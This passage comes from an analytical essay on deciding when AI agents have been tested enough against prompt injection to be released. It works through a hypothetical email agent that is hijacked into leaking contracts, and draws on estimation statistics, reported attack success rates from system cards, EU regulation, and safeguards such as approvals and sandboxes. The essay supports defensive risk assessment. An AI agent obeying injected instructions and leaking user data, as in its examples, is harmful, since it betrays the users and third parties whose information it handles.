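The method can also help an automated attacker. Jones and colleagues used it to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. Its forecasts identified the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was the right choice more often. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

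*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests a related calculation. If a share *F* of test prompts have a risk below some limit, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds that limit is 1 − *F*^*n*. The study used 30% of its 7,725 prompts for testing and the other 70% to stand in for deployment, and the test prompts gave reliable forecasts for the rest. But all the prompts were paraphrases of 309 originals, so the new prompts were similar to the test prompts.

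These forecasts improve on counting failures because a company can get a warning before anything has gone wrong. But the company has to name the behaviour first, and the method has been checked only for increases of up to a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model, or prompts that differ in kind from the test set.

### Attackers who choose their inputs

All of these estimates predict the result of another test drawn from the same pool as the earlier ones, but an attacker's input doesn't come from that pool. Suppose one email in 10,000 makes the agent leak a contract. A tester who sends 3,000 random emails has a 74% chance of never seeing the leak. An attacker who discovers the right email can send it to every customer, and the old failure rate then no longer predicts how often the agent will leak.

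A weaker bound holds if attackers send no email more than *k* times as often as the testers do. Their success rate after *n* clean tests is then below about 3*k*/*n*, which is 1% for 3,000 tests and *k* = 10. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who keeps reusing one successful email, because that attacker may send it far more than *k* times as often as the testers do.

A company can get a sample closer to real attacks by collecting attacks from people, as in a public competition, but the prizes then affect the estimate. If entrants in a contest against the email agent made another 90,000 attempts by copying templates that already worked, *f*₁ would still be 12, *n* would be 100,000, and the discovery probability would fall from 0.12% to 0.012%. It would fall because the prizes gave entrants no reason to try the new ideas they still had. The Arena's straight line of successes doesn't help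 estimate the discovery probability either, because it counts successful attacks rather than kinds of attack.

The 0.12% figure no longer holds, but the rule of three still does for ordinary users whose emails resemble the test emails. The Chao1 minimum also holds, because attackers who search differently can add to the 52 techniques but can't remove any.

### Searchers who improve

Better tools distort estimates in the same way as a fuzzer that learns, but on a larger scale. Even within one of Böhme's runs, a forecast made after 10 minutes predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by 15 minutes. It covered 83.3% because it had found a way into new code.

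Something similar happened to forecasts for the whole software industry in 2026. In February FIRST, an association of security response teams, predicted about 59,000 new CVE entries for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). The same method had been off by only 7.5% the year before. By June FIRST expected about 66,000, and Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes the increase mostly to AI tools that search for flaws on their own. Even the June forecast looks low, since monthly publication had risen to 10,740 entries by August.

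The cause is less certain than the increase. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that publication up to April was 46% above forecast, and attributed almost all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly increased their output. It also gives FIRST's forecast as 43,757, well below the median FIRST published, which makes the excess look larger. Epoch AI (2026), writing about a further jump in July, thinks that flaws have almost certainly become easier to find, but that more people may also be looking for them.

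The total may well stay inside FIRST's interval, but only because the interval's upper bound is almost four times its lower bound. An estimate for a single product can fail more completely. For years experts failed to find the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced, and no calculation based on those failures would have predicted when someone would succeed.

When a better searcher arrives, the company's minimum estimate of the number of flaws still holds if the new searcher can reach everything the old one could. But the company must re-estimate the discovery probability from the new searcher's results.

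### Systems that change

These estimates apply only to the version that was tested. If the company retrains the email agent's model, 3,000 tests without a failure on the old model don't bound the new one's failure rate. The Chao1 minimum no longer holds either, because the training may have removed ten techniques at once, and a new feature may have added others.

In ordinary software, a change often affects only part of a program. *Raise or Check?* (2026) presents a method for deciding when a change calls for extra fuzzing. The method estimates how likely each day's changes are to have introduced a vulnerability, partly from how much of the changed code the fuzzer reached, and adds fuzzing time on the riskiest days. The researchers built and tested it on 15 projects, with 15,210 days of changes and 968 vulnerability reports. A company could use the same idea to keep its old results for the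 parts of a program that a change can't affect, but not for a language model, because retraining may affect any part of it.

The old attacks remain useful as tests for the new version, but passing them shows only that those attacks no longer work. GPT-5.6 withstood all the human attacks from the late-2025 contest, but some of GPT-Red's new attacks succeeded.

### A new class has no count

How testers group attacks into kinds can determine the Good-Turing and Chao1 estimates. The email agent's testers counted 40 techniques. If they treat every change of wording as a new kind, nearly every successful attack is unique, and they will expect new kinds indefinitely. If they group attacks by underlying cause, all 40 techniques belong to one class, prompt injection. No class has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding another is zero, and the estimated total is one.

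That zero would have been just as wrong for anyone testing a program in 1997, before SQL injection had a name. An attack with an unfamiliar cause either goes unnoticed or gets a familiar label, so it adds nothing to *f*₁. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) makes the same point about fuzzers, whose guarantees hold only for the kinds of vulnerability that the program's checks can recognise.

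The historical table can't be used to estimate what has not been found. It records only first discoveries, so each of its twelve kinds of attack appears once, and Good-Turing would always put the chance that the next entry is new at 100%. There is also no meaningful sample size *n*, since nobody recorded the searches that failed.

A company can avoid part of this problem by counting harms instead of causes. If the oracle is a planted password, for example, 3,000 clean tests bound the rate of password leaks at 0.1%. This includes leaks from unidentified causes, as long as the test emails trigger those causes as often as real emails do. If an attacker later invents a kind of email unlike any in the tests, the bound doesn't apply to it, however many tests the agent has passed.

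## Deciding that enough has been found to deploy

Tests can show that some failures are unlikely to exceed a certain rate, but someone still has to decide what rate is low enough for release. Existing rules generally don't require a maker to find every flaw, but they differ in how they treat the flaws that remain.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most software and hardware that connects to a device or network. If a company sells the email agent as an app, the Act covers the app and any of the company's servers that the app needs to work. The app must be "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" when it goes on sale. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions.

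The European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* (Cyber Resilience Act) confirm that products need not be free of all vulnerabilities. In one example, a phone's password check fails only if someone physically tampers with the device, perhaps with a laser. The maker may conclude that this flaw isn't exploitable in practice and sell the phone.

This requirement doesn't cover classes that nobody knows about yet, and a company could even benefit from not looking for them. To counter that, the European Union requires a risk assessment before sale and "effective and regular tests and reviews" of security, but it doesn't specify how much testing to do. Makers must also limit attack surfaces and reduce the impact of incidents, which helps indirectly against unknown attacks.

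The word "known" is hard to interpret for an email agent. OpenAI wrote in its post on Atlas that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. If knowing about this class of attack were enough to break the rule, no email agent could go on sale. If "known" refers to specific attacks that work, the company can comply by fixing each one its testers find, even though others remain. The second reading fits the Act better because the Act defines a vulnerability as a flaw of a product.

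### ISO 21448

The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise when an automated car's specification or performance falls short. One clause addresses the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. Such a scenario might be a picture of a stop sign on the back of a van, if no engineer had thought to test it. Another clause covers what makers should watch for once the cars are in operation.

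The aim is to shrink the set of such scenarios. ASAM, an association that develops vehicle-testing standards, says in *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* that a carmaker needs evidence that the car drives safely in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting further unknown, unsafe ones is "sufficiently low".

*Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) explains how engineers quantify this decision. An acceptance criterion is the tolerable risk, usually based on records of crashes or deaths per mile or hour. A validation target is the number of hours or miles of testing the maker needs to show that the car meets the criterion. If the criterion were one crash per million hours, the rule of three would require three million hours without a crash.

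This method can cover new kinds of hazard, because testers count crashes whatever their cause. But it works only if the hazard turns up as often in testing as it does after deployment. That is a reasonable hope for roads but not for an email agent, because attackers choose what to send it.

### The EU code of practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with EU law. The European Commission notes that these commitments apply only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

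Signatories must do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviours. They may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must account for tests that fail to reveal what a model can do, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and people getting around the safeguards. A company whose earlier tests missed something important should therefore leave a wider margin. Signatories must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for release would no longer hold.

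The code therefore makes some allowance for unknown attacks. However, companies apply the acceptance test to risks they have identified and to four that the code names: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A stolen contract probably doesn't belong to any of those four. The code also covers models and not the products built on them, so a company that builds an email agent on someone else's model has no duties under it.

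### System cards with attempt budgets

In July 2026, Anthropic released a system card, the report an AI company publishes about a new model, for Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the card reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. In a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. When the model used extended thinking without its surrounding safeguards, Anthropic measured a success rate of 3.70%.

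If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the rule of three would put the share of similar scenarios that this attacker could break below about 2.3%. A more persistent attacker might break more. Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers coding, computer use and browser use separately, shows the effect of persistence. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against an agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

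As in the Arena, some scenarios must have been much harder than others, because otherwise 200 attempts would have broken nearly all of them. The two results at 200 attempts equal 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios.

These cards report how well a model resisted particular attackers given a stated number of attempts. An attacker that adapts could find a new technique during the test, but its success rate doesn't limit how often classes of attack it didn't try could succeed. The rates also don't determine whether to release the model, because somebody still has to choose the number of attempts and the highest acceptable rate.

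### Five stopping rules for the email agent

Suppose the email agent's testers made their 10,000 attempts over 20 working days, at 500 a day. They found 40 techniques that worked, the last one two days before testing ended. The estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds with an unseen technique is 0.12%. A second team then made 1,000 attempts and found 20 techniques, all already known to the first team. The company plans to repair all 40 techniques before release, and we assume for simplicity that the repairs work and change nothing else.

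The agent will have 100,000 users and bring them benefits worth $1 million a month. Attackers will send it 50,000 malicious emails a month, and each success will cost a user $5,000.

| Stopping rule | Limit chosen | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget spent | 10,000 attempts | 10,000 | Release |
| No new finding for a set period | 5 working days | 2 days | Keep testing |
| Discovery probability below a threshold | 0.1% | 0.12% | Keep testing |
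| Independent team finds nothing new | 1,000 attempts | Nothing new | Release |
| Expected harm below benefit | $1 million a month | $300,000 a month | Release |

The budget rule is easy to plan for, but the decision doesn't depend on what the testers find. The company would stop after 10,000 attempts even if a new technique were turning up every hour. A minimum budget is more defensible. Samwald and colleagues consider it appropriate to allow at least 20 business days for designing and running most model evaluations. That gives testers enough time to do the work, but it doesn't mean they have found enough.

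Waiting for five days without a new finding takes the results into account, but how much evidence those days provide depends on how many attempts the testers make. At 500 attempts a day, five days contain 2,500 attempts. If each attempt still had a 0.12% chance of finding something new, the team would have only a 5% chance of finding nothing new in that time. At 100 attempts a day, that chance would be 55%. The company should therefore count attempts instead of days, and check that the testers are still trying new ideas.

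The discovery-probability rule uses more of the data, but the estimate here is too uncertain to decide whether to deploy, because its plausible range of 0.02% to 0.22% includes the limit. If the number of techniques seen once stayed at 12, four more days of testing would bring the estimate down to 0.1%. Reaching 0.01% would take another 220 working days. The company might accept four days and refuse 220, in which case the time needed for testing has partly determined the threshold.

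The first team's data imply that at least 12 techniques are missing, although capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 40 × 20 / 20 = 40, which would leave none. Both teams probably found the easy techniques, which would make the capture-recapture estimate too low. The second team could also have missed new techniques by chance. Even if the discovery probability is 0.12%, a team that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 30% chance of finding nothing new. A team with different skills or tools would be a better check. If the company compared threat models instead, it might never be able to stop, because teams in those experiments kept listing threats that others had missed.

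The last rule compares harm with benefit. If attackers succeed as often as the testers would with unseen techniques, 0.12% of 50,000 emails would lead to 60 thefts and cost $300,000, well below the $1 million benefit. But if one attacker found an email that works on half of the users and sent it to everyone, the 50,000 thefts would cost $250 million. Releasing the agent would then be worthwhile only if such an attack happened less than about once in 30 years, and none of the testing can show that.

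If the company counted vulnerability classes instead of techniques, the first four rules would all permit release, because every attack so far has been prompt injection. A comparison of harm and benefit can include an undiscovered class, but somebody has to guess how likely it is and how much damage it would do. That guess is weak, but leaving it out amounts to assuming the risk is zero.

### What happens after a miss

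The company can do more to limit the damage from a mass attack than to make one less likely. Suppose the attack reaches 5,000 vulnerable users an hour, and the company turns off the agent's outgoing mail after two hours. Thefts fall from 50,000 to 10,000. If the agent also needs approval before writing to a new recipient, and employees refuse nine out of ten malicious requests, thefts fall to 1,000.

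| Protection | Cost of one mass attack | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250 million | Once in 30 years |
| Switch-off after two hours | $50 million | Once in 6 years |
| Switch-off and approval | $5 million | Once in 5 months |

The break-even frequency is how often the attack could happen before its harm exceeded the benefit, after allowing for the ordinary thefts. The test results are the same in all three rows, but with both protections the company could tolerate mass attacks about 70 times as often. A company that can't improve its estimate of unknown attacks may therefore gain more by working on its response.

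How quickly a company can fix a flaw found after release depends on the product. If an agent runs on the company's own servers, the company can update it for everyone at once. Log4j's maintainers could not update the programs that contained their library. A hardware maker may be unable to fix a flaw completely. Products that are harder to fix need more testing before release, because any flaw the testing misses will last longer.

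A two-hour switch-off procedure also helps only if someone notices the attack. Employees would soon report thousands of strange emails, but an attacker who takes one contract a month could go undetected for years. Fixing the agent wouldn't recover the stolen contracts either. After 6,000 attempts to attack one AI assistant had failed, Willison (2026) warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. He advised against deploying a system if prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

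EU law now requires makers to be able to fix vulnerabilities through updates, normally for at least five years. If they learn that a product doesn't meet the security requirements, they must correct, withdraw or recall it. If they learn that attackers are using a vulnerability, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes the online platform for these reports.

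The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, but most of the Act's other duties don't start until 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The duty to fix is also limited. In an example from the European Commission, a router contains a faulty library whose functions it never uses, and its maker may document the flaw and remove the library in the next regular release.

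### Designs that restrict a compromised agent

Limits on damage, such as requiring approval for new recipients, apply no matter what made the agent misbehave. This is a large advantage over training a model on known attacks.

OpenAI uses several such limits. It runs code in a sandbox to prevent the model from making harmful changes, and its agent pauses for approval before sensitive steps such as a purchase. Users can have the agent browse while logged out, so a hijacked agent can't act through their accounts. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, the user must keep the tab open and watch, and the agent pauses if they leave.

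These limits make the product less useful. An email agent that can't see the mailbox is very safe but useless, and one that asks for approval before every message saves little time. People who approve fifty routine requests a day may also stop reading them, so the assumption that they refuse nine out of ten malicious ones could be far too optimistic. The company would do better to ask for approval only when the recipient is new or the attachment is confidential.

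Limits can also fail or leave gaps. OpenAI had separated ChatGPT's web-reading model from users' memories, but Tenable's researchers still got instructions across. Requiring approval for new recipients doesn't stop an attacker from slanting a summary or making the agent delete an invoice. The company has to work out which harms each limit blocks and test the limit itself, which is usually easier than testing the model.

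### Staged release and bounties

In a staged release, a company gives the product to a small group first and expands access as evidence accumulates. Samwald and colleagues list this as a possible safety measure, and Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was an example. Limiting the email agent to 1,000 users would reduce the cost of its worst mass attack from $250 million to $2.5 million.

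The small group also provides limited evidence. If 1,000 users have no thefts in a month, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.3% per user per month. For 100,000 users, that still allows up to 300 thefts a month, costing $1.5 million, which is more than the benefit. To lower that limit to $1 million, the company would need no thefts among 1,500 users for a month, or 1,000 for six weeks. Even then, attackers may have ignored the small group and may become interested only after the full release.

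Anthropic first released its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, as a research preview, then more widely with new safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, an attacker combined techniques already known to be effective and had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 7.6% under the old safeguards and 1.4% under the new ones. But this comparison doesn't show that the preview's users contributed to the improvement, and it doesn't measure how well the safeguards stop new kinds of attack.

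Bounties give outsiders a reason to keep looking for attacks after release. OpenAI pays researchers who show a realistic attack that could expose users' data. Because the rule defines the harm, a researcher can earn a reward for causing it in a new way. The rule wouldn't clearly cover an attack that slants a summary without exposing any data. A company that wants reports of other harms has to name them or pay for unlisted ones at its discretion.

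Outside researchers also need permission to examine models. The code by Samwald and colleagues requires signatories to give suitable outside evaluators free access to their models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

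### The dispute over testing on users

Critics can object that releasing a product while still searching for ways to attack it makes users into unpaid testers. The company collects the revenue even when it finds an attack too late to keep users from losing documents. Users also have to do some of the work of preventing attacks. OpenAI advises them to check confirmation requests carefully and to avoid broad instructions, such as asking an agent to review their emails and take "whatever action is needed". But handling email without detailed instructions is much of the reason to have an email agent.

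OpenAI replies in part that it explains the risks so that users can make informed decisions. Informed users can reasonably accept some risk, but nobody can inform them about a class of attack that hasn't been discovered. The other party to a stolen contract also never agreed to the risk, and may not know that an agent was reading the contract.

EU law permits some testing of this kind. Member states can't block unfinished software that fails the Act's requirements if the maker offers it only for testing, for a limited period, and with a visible sign that it doesn't comply. The exception doesn't cover safety components regulated by other EU product laws. The sign protects the person who installs the software more than the people who write to her.

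Defenders of early release reply that some classes of attack appear only in use. History gives them some support. Prompt injection became public after thousands of developers had built products on GPT-3, and researchers learned of the class behind Log4Shell from malware. A company that waited until its own staff had found everything might never release its product and still miss what outsiders would notice.

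However, most of these discoveries needed only outsiders with access, and few depended on anyone being harmed. Goodside could have found prompt injection in an account with no private data in it. OpenAI's attacker found the new attacks on Atlas after launch, but in a simulator, so that case is better evidence for continuing to search than for releasing early. Ordinary use doesn't always add much. When Anthropic piloted Claude Opus 5 inside and outside the company, the feedback it tracked on the model's alignment and character contained nothing fully new compared with its assessments of earlier models, though those users weren't trying to attack the model.

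So the reply justifies giving many outsiders realistic accounts filled with invented emails before the agent handles real ones. It justifies exposing real mailboxes only to test what those accounts can't reproduce, such as criminals with a reason to attack and the unusual ways real companies connect their software. For that stage, the company could start with volunteers whose mail is not confidential, require approval for outgoing messages and agree in advance to pay for losses. Having to pay would give the company a direct reason to keep searching for attacks, though it would not undo a leak.
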